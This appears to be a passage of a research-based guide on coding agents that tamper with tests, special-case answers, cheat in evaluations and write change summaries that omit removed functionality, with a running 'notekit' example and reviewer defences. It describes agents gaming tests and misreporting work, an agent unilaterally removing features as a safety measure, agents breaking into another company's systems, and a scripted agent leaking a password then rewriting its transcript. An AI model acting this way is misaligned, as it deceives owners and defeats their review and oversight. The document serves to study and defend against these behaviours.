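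In a June report, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, said it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The report doesn't give the rate, and its definition of cheating includes any use of bugs in the test environment or of strategies that the task forbids. The cheating was common enough to make the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates how long a task that the model completes half the time would take a human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

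OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI's own system card for the model also acknowledges instances of cheating on tasks. A low rate in one evaluation doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

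### Test changes in merged pull requests

Impossible tasks are designed to create a conflict that may be rare in ordinary work. Milanese and colleagues studied 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Coding agents had contributed to 18,375 of them, which the researchers compared with human-authored pull requests of the same size in the same project.

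The agent-supported pull requests were less likely to delete tests than human-authored ones, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.77. Among pull requests that changed only tests, 4.6% of agent-supported ones in a typical project deleted at least one test, compared with 8.1% of human-authored ones. The gap was smaller for tests of code that the same pull request had changed (3.7% compared with 4.6%). Agent-supported pull requests also modified existing tests less often and added new ones more often, which fits agents' tendency to add code rather than delete it.

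Milanese and colleagues also counted modified tests that had an explicit check before the change and none afterwards. A check could be an assertion, a statement that the test expects an error, or a confirmation that the code had called a stand-in object. Agent-supported pull requests removed every check from 0.79% of the tests they modified, compared with 0.49% for human-authored ones. A few projects accounted for most of these losses, and some may have been harmless because the check had only moved into a helper function. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

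Change E would not appear in either count because it leaves the test in place and swaps one assertion for another. The study would record one removed assertion and one added, just as it would for an edit that made the test stricter. In a typical project, agents removed or rewrote assertions in 14.0% of the tests they modified, and people did so in 13.9%.

Merged pull requests have also passed any review the project requires. Reviewers may have rejected the worst cases of tampering or had them corrected before merging, and neither would show up in the data. The low rates therefore measure how often tampering gets merged, not how often agents attempt it. Some reviews may have been brief, since projects merged the median agent-supported pull request after 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the median human-authored one.

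### Does training teach agents to tamper?

Developers often train coding agents on programming tasks by rewarding the attempts that pass the tests. If an attempt passes because the agent tampered with a test, the reward makes the agent more likely to tamper again.

Two Anthropic experiments support this explanation. In a November 2025 study, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people and sabotage work. In August 2026, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this version cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model,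 unless researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

The experiments show that flawed rewards can teach a model to cheat, but the researchers chose the flaws or supplied the hints. Data from more ordinary training is harder to interpret. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed one model's behaviour on its training tasks. The model tampered with tests in 3.69% of attempts and with the harness, the software that runs the tests, in 8.25%. Those attempts passed 47.29% and 41.47% of the time, respectively, below the average of 59.99%. So tampering generally didn't help the model pass. It may still have earned rewards on hard tasks that the model would otherwise have failed, but the averages can't confirm this.

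Developers can reduce the problem during training. The Qwen Team removed training tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and monitored the agent's actions for cheating. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Cheating here includes finding a published solution as well as tampering with tests.

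### Pressure, conflict and consistency

An agent might also tamper with a test because its attempts keep failing and it has to finish. Zhong and colleagues found some support for this. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average violation rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

Ghosh found that repeated failure had little effect on violations. Of 55 violations by the Claude 5.5 models, 16 came before the agent had run any tests, and the median violation came at the model's fourth response. The number of earlier failed test runs predicted violations no better than chance. The agents read the test, saw the contradiction and wrote code to fit the test. Zhong and colleagues also found more violations on easy tasks than on hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if frustration or repeated failure caused them.

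Having no acceptable way to stop seems to matter more, at least for some models. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's violation rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI also named "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed to the attack, according to *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026).

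The best-supported explanation is a conflict between the instruction and the test. Gomez gave agents some programming problems with sound tests and others with defective tests, which rejected some correct solutions or contained wrong data. Without countermeasures, eight models reward hacked in 23.6% of attempts at the problems with defective tests, but almost never when the tests were sound.

Telling agents to stop and explain any faulty test can greatly reduce how often they break the rules. With loose instructions, GPT-5 and o3 both broke the rules on more than 85% of contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, even when the instructions didn't ask them to pass all the tests. With strict instructions to stop and explain, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

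An agent that removes functionality for safety reasons can create this kind of conflict even when the project's tests were sound. Once notekit's agent decides that safety requires a limit of 10 recipients, it can't both follow its own interpretation of the request and pass the sharing test.

The agent might then keep the limit because it has already chosen it. An agent that has written "limits spam" in its notes may interpret every later result with that purpose in mind. This is conjecture, since no study appears to have tested it. The *RepoClean* agent that deleted a necessary interface and wrote a test confirming its absence fits this explanation, but it could also have misunderstood the task. Researchers could test the idea by giving two groups of agents the same code, new limit and failing test. One group would have added the limit themselves, and the other would be told that a colleague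 had added it. If the first group altered the test more often, their earlier choice would be a likely cause.

### Protecting the original tests

The most direct remedy is to stop the agent from changing the tests. Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access on the altered SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests reduced violations to nearly zero, but agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and preserved performance on ordinary tasks. It helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, whose violations were mainly test edits. But an agent can still write incorrect code that passes a weak test, such as notekit's sharing test, which only counts receipts.

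Notekit's owner could make the existing test files read-only and let the agent add new tests in separate files. The settings and scripts that control which tests run need the same protection. In *The Verification Horizon*, agents tampered with the harness more than twice as often as with the tests.

If an existing test has to change, the agent can propose the edit in a separate pull request for the owner to approve, though this takes up the owner's time. In a typical project in the study by Milanese and colleagues, 21.7% of the agent-supported pull requests that changed both code and tests modified a test of the changed code. To receive fewer requests, the owner can allow mechanical edits, such as renaming a variable, without review once a tool has confirmed that the assertions are the same.

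A regression run with the original tests removes the benefit of test tampering, though it doesn't prevent it. The run should happen somewhere the agent can't reach. Ghosh copied the agent's files after its session ended and tested them in a fresh environment. However, legitimate test updates will also show up as failures, so somebody has to look at each failure.

### Adding one sentence to the instructions

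Ghosh tested whether a single sentence could reduce violations. Sonnet 5.5 attempted the same 60 tasks, each with one wrong expected value, under five sets of instructions:

| Sentence added to the instructions | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 of 60 |
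| An instruction not to special-case tests | 1 of 60 |

None of the sentences clearly lowered Sonnet's pass rate on unaltered tasks. It passed 28 or 29 of 30 with each sentence and 29 without any, but a sample of 30 is too small to reveal anything except a large drop.

The most effective sentence didn't mention an observer, so fear of detection can't be the whole explanation. The sentence named the exact violation Sonnet tended to commit, and an owner won't always know which violation to name. For example, a rule against special-casing might do little to prevent an edit like Change E.

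Ghosh also tested whether the agent would cheat when it thought it was unobserved. In one version, the instructions said that the session was recorded but offered a second, supposedly private tool. Sonnet broke the rules on 4 of 60 tasks and never used the private tool to write the offending code. In a parallel run with no notice about recording, it broke them on 24 tasks.

In an earlier pilot, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to fix code in a project whose tests contradicted each other. When the instructions didn't forbid test edits, it edited the contradictory test in 9 of 12 attempts and disclosed the edit in its report, sometimes describing it as a typo fix. When the instructions forbade test edits and asked the model to report if the tests could not all pass, it reported the problem in all 12 attempts. The tasks were simple and the model was weak, so the result may not apply to large projects.

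In Gomez's experiment, adding one sentence against reward hacking reduced its rate only from 23.6% to 16.9%. The Decoder reports that in the Anthropic study from November 2025, strict warnings against cheating during training led to more deception and sabotage, while telling the model that cheating was allowed led to much less. That finding is about how a model learns, so it gives a project owner no reason to permit test tampering.

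### A way to report a failing test

An agent that isn't allowed to edit tests needs another way to respond when a test seems wrong. Gomez gave agents a tool for reporting problems with the tests to an independent authority. She tested the tool alone and combined with a written policy that prohibited editing tests and hardcoding answers (returning a stored answer instead of computing it). Eight models each attempted nine problems with defective tests five times, for a total of 360 attempts per condition.

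| What the agent had | Attempts with reward hacking | Attempts classed as test tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 35 |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 22 |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 23 |
| Both | 5.3% | 15 |

The combination worked better than either part alone. It cut hardcoding from 50 attempts to 4, but test tampering only from 35 to 15. Two of the eight models, both Gemini, accounted for all the remaining reward hacking.

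Gomez detected no downside to using the policy and the reporting tool together. Agents solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, at about the same cost per attempt. The policy alone raised the cost by 14%. Agents didn't seem to use the reporting tool as an excuse to give up. The model that used it most often solved about as many problems as before, and its attempts with a report took longer than those without one.

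The reports also revealed defects that monitoring of the agents' reasoning had missed, which added 10.1 percentage points to the share of attempts in which a defect was found. Agents' reports identified a real defect 99.4% of the time.

That accuracy would probably be lower in a project like notekit. Every problem on which Gomez tested the tool had a defective test, so an agent that reported a defect was usually right. She used the problems with sound tests only as a comparison for agents without the tool. Nobody knows how often agents would report a sound test as defective after making a change that makes it fail. Gomez also excluded six models whose reward-hacking rate was below 8% in an initial trial, so her starting rate of 23.6% is not an average for current models.

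A report from notekit's agent should make it easy for the owner to disagree. It should describe the conflict without assuming that the test is at fault:

```text
Failing test: Sharing a note with 25 people should give 25 receipts.
Result now: 10 receipts.
Cause: I limited share() to 10 recipients to reduce spam.
Question: Do you want this limit? If not, I will remove it.
```

If nobody is available to answer, the agent can finish the rest of the work and submit the pull request with the failure visible.

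### A record the agent cannot edit

Comparing the files before and after a session can miss what happened in between. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet edited the test file, ran the tests and then restored the original, so the final files showed no trace of the edit. Such an edit may be harmless, for example if the agent made it to see whether the other checks pass. But if the agent then reports that the tests passed, the owner needs to know which version it ran.

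Ghosh therefore recorded every command outside the agent's environment and digitally signed each entry so that nobody could change it later without detection. He also recorded network activity and, in the later studies, a fingerprint of each file after every command. The signing tool is Ghosh's own, and outsiders have only his word that the agent couldn't reach its keys.

To show why the location of the record matters, Ghosh wrote a scripted agent that sent a planted password out of its environment and then rewrote its own transcript. A simple automated judge that read the edited transcript missed the leak, but the signed record still contained it. In a separate trial of 40 runs, Sonnet never altered its transcript, so this weakness may rarely matter for current models.

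A complete record is useful only if a person or program checks it. Fixed rules applied to Ghosh's record caught 27 of the 55 violations. A language model caught all 55, whether it read the full record or only the agent's final report, and flagged 5 of 202 honest attempts. These were short problems with obvious violations. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the language models that Zhong and colleagues used as reviewers caught between 42% and 65% of violations. In one case, an agent defended code that contradicted its instructions as necessary for "backward compatibility", and the reviewing model accepted this. A reviewer might just as easily accept "limits spam" as a reason for Change E.

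The easiest measure in Ghosh's study was to ask the agent what it had done. After each of the 55 violations, he told the agent that the task was over and asked it to report what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 reports, the agent admitted that the code contained a special case for the test. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 violations.

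## Does the agent's change summary report what the diff removed?

A change summary can omit a removal without containing a false statement. Notekit's agent wrote "Hardened input handling. All tests pass." Both sentences are arguably true, but neither mentions that users can no longer run macros. Few descriptions of agents' pull requests clearly contradict the code, but no study appears to have measured how often they omit lost functionality.

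Reviewers rely on the summary because it is much shorter than the diff and they rarely watch the agent work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers often hand over a task, return to a report and use it to decide what to inspect. Later agents may also depend on these reports. For example, an agent that later reads "Hardened input handling" won't learn from it that notekit once had macros.

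An omission is harder to catch than a false claim. If an agent claims to have added a test, a reviewer can look for that test in the diff. If the agent doesn't mention that it deleted `run_macro`, nothing in the summary prompts the reviewer to look for the deletion, so the reviewer has to start from the diff to find it.

### How often descriptions clearly mismatch the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each description a similarity score between 0 and 1:

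similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the diff contains the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The task-type part checks whether the wording suits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". A score below 0.61 counted as a clear mismatch.

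By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly didn't match the code. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin, and it was higher for refactoring (3.5%) than for new features (1.5%).

The true rate is probably higher. Gong and colleagues labelled 600 pull requests by hand and found that the score flagged only 54.8% of the clear mismatches, and that 74.2% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches. If those figures held for the whole collection, the true rate would be about 2.4%.

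The score would also miss a single undisclosed removal, because it never checks whether the description mentions a particular change. Notekit's summary mentions tests and the diff edits a test file, so the file types match. Change E, the edit to the sharing test, therefore makes the summary look more accurate. The word "hardened" also suits a bug fix. If both parts score 1, the total is at least 0.7 even with a scope score of 0, so the summary can't fall below the threshold just for being too short.

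Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 pull requests with partial or clear mismatches by the type of mismatch. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. The description understated the scope of the change in another 22.0% and contained placeholder text in 18.8%. Understated scope was the most common problem in refactoring, at 40.5%. Descriptions that understated the scope could have omitted additions or edits as well as removals. Many of the pull requests were sampled because the score had flagged them, so the sample probably underrepresents omissions that the score can't detect.

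Some of the claims about missing changes may come from unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". An empty diff removes nothing, so these cases provide little evidence about capability loss.

### Why a high similarity score can hide an omission

Two other studies found that agents' descriptions generally fit their code about as well as people's do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. The study used CodeBERT, a model trained on code and ordinary text, to turn each description and each diff into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the two lists were. Scores closer to 1 mean a closer match. The average was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people.

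Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* that agents described individual commits better than people did, with a median similarity of 0.72 compared with 0.68. Agents described whole pull requests slightly worse than people did (0.86 compared with 0.88).

These scores measure whether two texts are about similar things, not whether one covers everything in the other. If a pull request makes 20 changes and its description mentions 19, the description and the diff will still get a high similarity score. Ogenrwot and Businge also removed the plus and minus signs from the diffs before comparing them, so a diff that deletes `run_macro` would get the same score as one that adds it. Even the worst match among the agents' pull requests scored 0.72, so a high score is weak evidence of an accurate description.

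For whole pull requests, Pham and Ghaleb compared the description with the commit messages instead of the diff. If notekit's agent had written "Hardened input handling" in both places, the two would have matched perfectly. For individual commits, Pham and Ghaleb compared the agent's message with one that a model wrote from the diff, but the model's message could leave out the same removal. They acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

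### Checking each claim

False or unsupported claims look much more common when researchers check each statement separately. Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports by coding agents with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.24%). This rate is so much higher than 1.7% partly because one unsupported sentence was enough for a report to count. The records also let the researchers check claims about tests and deployments, which a diff can't confirm.

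In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work achieved. For example, one agent reported "All changes are in place" after adding a drop-down list to one form, but other controls on the same page still used text boxes.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found inaccurate reports in 22.58% of 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work. The share of episodes with inaccurate reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although episodes became less frequent overall. These episodes don't include removals that the developer never noticed.

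Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the agent's records. It found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.71% when they simply asked the same model to look for them. But FaithDetector starts from the report's claims, so it could check notekit's summary and find nothing false.

### Can models detect an omission?

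Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, a benchmark of 52,127 commit messages paired with diffs. They used a language model to alter accurate messages in seven ways, one of which was to leave out a significant change. They then asked six openly available models whether each message matched its diff.

The models appear to have caught 63.8% of the mismatches on average and correctly accepted 85.95% of the accurate messages. The paper reports these two figures the other way around, but its accuracy figures and its results for each type of mismatch add up only if the two are swapped.

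The table shows the share of mismatches that each model caught for three of the seven types.

| Model | Change left out | Change invented | Wrong purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 85% | 94% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81% | 96% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73% | 84% | 50% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 64% | 45% | 41% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55% | 60% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 17% | 16% |

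The three strongest models caught invented changes more often than omitted ones. Asking Kimi-K2 to reason step by step raised its detection of omissions to 90%, but also raised the share of accurate messages it wrongly flagged from 17% to 22%.

These results may not carry over to agents' pull requests. The benchmark has only 176 omissions, all artificial, and the average diff covers 36 lines in fewer than three files. Its altered messages describe some changes and leave out others, whereas a message like "Hardened input handling" is too vague to describe any specific change. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and no later study appears to report how well newer models detect omissions.

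A plausible but false reason can also mislead a model. One altered message in the benchmark said that removing a line of debugging code would improve monitoring, but the developers had removed it because it could cause a bug. None of the prompting methods led the models to reject the false explanation.

### Matching the summary with the diff

A reviewer can look for undisclosed losses in four steps:

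1. Without reading the summary, list everything that the diff removes or weakens.
2. List the claims in the summary.
3. Match each loss with a claim that discloses it.
4. Return the unmatched items to the agent and ask for an explanation.

Reading the diff before the agent's summary prevents the summary from influencing what the reviewer notices. A second model could list the removed code for the reviewer, as long as it isn't given the summary.

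The first step has to cover added lines as well as deleted ones, in tests as well as code. If a block of code is missing, the reviewer should check whether the agent moved it before counting it as a loss. For a large diff, the interface comparison and any failing tests provide a starting list. Each entry should describe what users lose.

In the third step, a claim counts as disclosure only if someone who reads it could tell what has changed for users. For notekit, the result is:

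| Change | What the diff does | Closest claim in the summary | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Users can't run macros | "Hardened input handling" | No |
| B | Old notes saved as pickle files no longer open | "Hardened input handling" | No |
| C | `fetch` stops following redirects by default | "Hardened input handling" | No |
| D | Only the first 10 recipients get a note | None | No |
| E | The sharing test expects 10 receipts instead of 25 | "All tests pass" | No |

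"Hardened input handling" may describe the purpose of Changes A to C, but it doesn't mention macros, pickle files or redirects. "All tests pass" is true only because of Change E. The owner could send the agent this message:

```text
Your summary doesn't mention these changes:
A. Users can't run macros.
B. Notes saved as pickle files no longer open.
C. fetch() doesn't follow redirects by default.
D. share() ignores everyone after the tenth recipient.
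E. The sharing test now expects 10 receipts instead of 25.
For each one, explain why it is necessary and who approved it.
If nobody approved it, restore the old behaviour or ask me.
```

The agent can restore the old behaviour, propose the removal explicitly, or show that nothing was lost. The owner should also verify the agent's answer. For example, if it replies that macros still work through a different function, the owner should run a macro to check.

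Claims that match nothing in the diff should also go back to the agent. In one case Yang and colleagues examined, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places. At one of those places, it had added only supporting code, and the tooltip never appeared there.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) suggests that telling agents which files were deleted can reduce the number of deletions that remain. In its experiment, a checking tool reported violations of project rules in pull requests that each added a small feature, and agents had to correct them. They often did so by deleting a file that the pull request had added. When the tool also reported deleted files, the number of runs that ended with such a file missing fell from 29 to 2 out of 125 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 17 to 0 for Claude Fable 5.1. The features were new, so the result may not hold for features that people already use.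 Wynter's company sells the tool.

The tool reported only deleted or emptied files. Across the experiment, agents made 21 repairs that kept the file but removed the new behaviour. Wynter found these by inspecting the diffs. A list based on missing files or functions would also miss Change D.

### Asking the agent to list what it removed

The owner can also ask for a section headed "Removed or restricted" in every summary. This prompts the agent to look for lost functionality and report it. It also makes some omissions easier to catch, because a reviewer can check an answer of "None" against the diff.

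Asking the agent for a report may help, since the agents in Ghosh's study disclosed their special-case code when he asked for one. No study appears to have tested whether a standard section for removals in the change summary has the same effect.

An agent's admissions may also be more reliable than its claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record.

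But a list of admitted removals isn't necessarily complete. Notekit's agent might write:

```text
Removed or restricted:
- load() no longer reads pickle files.
- share() sends a note to at most 10 people.
```

Both entries are true, but the list leaves out macros and redirects. The agent may have forgotten an early edit, regarded the new default in `fetch` as an improvement instead of a restriction, or failed to notice a side effect.

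A partial list can also discourage further checking. In one of Wynter's tasks, four calls to a function were broken, but the tool reported only one. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed just that call in four of five runs, although without the tool it fixed the whole problem every time. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the agent's list, so it's best to read the list only after working through the diff.

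Yang and colleagues warn that agents rewarded only for avoiding false claims can score well by leaving things out. An evaluation of agents' summaries should therefore also count the lost functionality that they fail to mention.

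## Can a second model find what the first one removed?

A second model can compare the old code with the agent's diff and report what users have lost. No study appears to have measured how many removals made for safety reasons such a reviewer would find. On other tasks, models notice added material much more readily than missing material, and the wording of the question affects what they report.

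### What to give the reviewer

The reviewer needs at least the diff, the complete old code and the owner's request. In notekit, the diff shows that `run_macro` is gone, the old code shows what the function did and what else called it, and the request shows whether the owner asked for the removal.

The reviewer should start a new conversation instead of continuing the agent's, so it doesn't read the agent's reasons before it sees the changes. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a review system that works this way at the company GA technologies.

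The reviewer should also be unable to edit the code, because its edits could remove more functionality. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), an experiment on 465 agent-written pull requests, the reviewing agents could read the whole project before and after each change, but only a separate agent could edit files. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which tests whether Claude should review Codex's programs or the reverse, counts the errors that a review introduces as well as those it fixes.

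As in the four-step comparison, the reviewer should list any lost functionality before it sees the agent's summary. A feature inventory lets the owner ask the reviewer specific questions, such as whether users can still open a note saved as a pickle file, instead of asking whether anything is missing.

A reviewer that can run code can also check whether a suspected change in behavior is real, for example by calling `share` with 25 people on both versions and counting the notes sent. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents have an advantage over people because they can read the full file, the tests and the project's history together, then run the tests. But the reviewer still has to choose inputs that expose the difference, such as a redirecting address when testing `fetch`.

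### Why missing text is hard to notice

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can name what was deleted from a text. They removed about 10% of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and GitHub pull request diffs. They gave each model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list what was missing. The benchmark has 4,302 examples.

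The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model reports. Suppose that a reviewer reports five losses in notekit, and three of them are among the four real ones (Changes A to D). Its precision is 60% (3/5) and its recall is 75% (3/4). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

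In this example, F1 is about 67%. The table gives F1 scores for five of the 14 models that Fu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| o3-mini, with reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
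| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |

No model scored above 40.0% at finding lines removed from pull requests. When Fu and colleagues inserted unrelated lines instead, the three models they tested all scored at least 86.2%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss deletions because they process text by relating each piece to other pieces, and a deletion leaves no piece to relate to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. With reasoning turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests rose from 35.7% to 64.9%.

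These results are dated, since every model in the table is at least a year old. The AbsenceBench website still lists 14 models with Gemini 2.5 Flash at the top, and nobody appears to have published scores for the leading models of 2026.

The benchmark also differs from an ordinary review, where the diff already shows which lines the agent deleted. The reviewer can see that notekit's `return load_pickle(path)` is gone, but has to work out that people with old notes can no longer open them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't test this kind of inference.

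AbsenceBench resembles real review more closely when an agent moves code. If an agent moves 300 lines to another file and leaves out two, the diff shows 300 removed lines in one place and 298 added lines in another, and the two lost lines look like the other removed lines. A simple program can find them by comparing the two blocks, so the owner shouldn't rely on a model to find them. The model is more useful for explaining what the two lines did.

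### Results from 2026

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty when the missing item is a fact instead of a line. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they studied models that check AI-written medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error, then measured how often a model gave the flawed note the lower score, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Across eight versions of the task, models succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

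Neither asking the model eight times instead of once nor adding completeness to the instructions made much difference. Breaking the task into two steps helped more. The model first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether each one was in the note. With one such prompt, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the correct notes, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best ordinary scoring method. It still missed most omissions, and the two-step procedure may not explain the whole gain, because the prompt also let the model reason at length and the ordinary methods did not.

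Both methods struggled when another part of the note still mentioned the missing fact. Similarly, if an agent deletes the pickle loader but notekit's documentation still describes it, a reviewer that reads the documentation may conclude that the feature works.

The evidence from medical notes applies only indirectly to code, and Fox and colleagues use a judge of this kind in their own commercial product. But their result supports giving the reviewer a feature inventory, because the reviewer can then check each item on a list instead of answering an open question about what is missing.

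A model can draft such a list from the old code, but the draft may also have gaps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked models which words in a short list met a rule, such as containing a double letter. The largest Qwen2.5 model reached an F1 of 77% when it judged the words one at a time, but 48% when it listed all the matching words at once. Models that reviewed finished lists also caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. These models answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost closed the gap between judging and listing on simple rules, but reasoning didn't reliably help models write complete test suites. The owner should therefore use an inventory that people have reviewed, where one exists.

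### Finding bugs is a different task

Most research on model reviewers measures whether they find bugs. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compares models' comments on a pull request with a reference list of real problems and calculates precision, recall and F1. Its categories are security, bugs, architecture, performance and best practice, so a lost feature could count as a bug but has no category of its own.

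*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests models over several rounds of review, with the code changing between rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 scores in most programming languages. Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 reported problems cautiously, so their recall was low. Two existing review tools also had low recall, so a short list of comments from such a tool is weak evidence that nothing else is wrong.

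Models can also mistake correct code for faulty code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that they systematically "overcorrect" in this way when they judge whether code meets its requirements.

A reviewer with high recall for bugs could still miss lost functionality. Bugs are usually accidents, and a reviewer can often recognise one because the code doesn't do what its author seems to have intended. But when an agent removes functionality for safety, the code does what the agent intended. Change C sets `follow_redirects=False`, and the new `fetch` stops following redirects by default, as intended, so a reviewer looking for mistakes has no reason to report it.

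Filters that remove weak comments could make this worse. In Kleene, a reviewing agent reports a problem only if it could cause a fault or future maintenance work, affects others who write similar code, and is backed by reasons that would persuade the developer. These tests are sensible for ordinary comments, but the removal of notekit's macros might fail the first two, since the remaining code works and nobody else needs to copy it. Kleene records the comments it withdraws but never shows them to the developer.

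Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its own review tool. These figures don't show how many problems the tool misses. The tool runs several agents that look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings for false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change.

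Anthropic's documentation says that users can mark a comment as useful or wrong, and that the company uses these reactions to tune the tool. This can reduce false alarms, but users can't use reactions to report problems the tool missed. No code-review benchmark appears to score the detection of lost functionality separately, so neither users nor researchers have a good measure of how often tools miss it.

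### Would the reviewer make the same mistake?

A second reviewer adds less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Using another company's model therefore helps, but it doesn't make the review independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also shared errors with a different kind of model built for making judgements.

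Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much this reduces the value of a panel. Among ten model judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They calculate that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same figure if every pair is equally correlated:

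effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here, n is the number of judges and r is the correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Two would be equivalent to about 1.7, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five.

TensorBench, the benchmark of changes to the Scorch library, shows one way to limit a model's favouritism towards its own work. Yan and Kjolstad had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 examine all 1,393 runs for signs that agents had gamed the tests, such as empty patches, weakened old tests, or new tests that could never fail. Both models had also taken part as agents, so for each one's runs, only the other's verdict counted. For the other five agents, a verdict counted only if both judges agreed.

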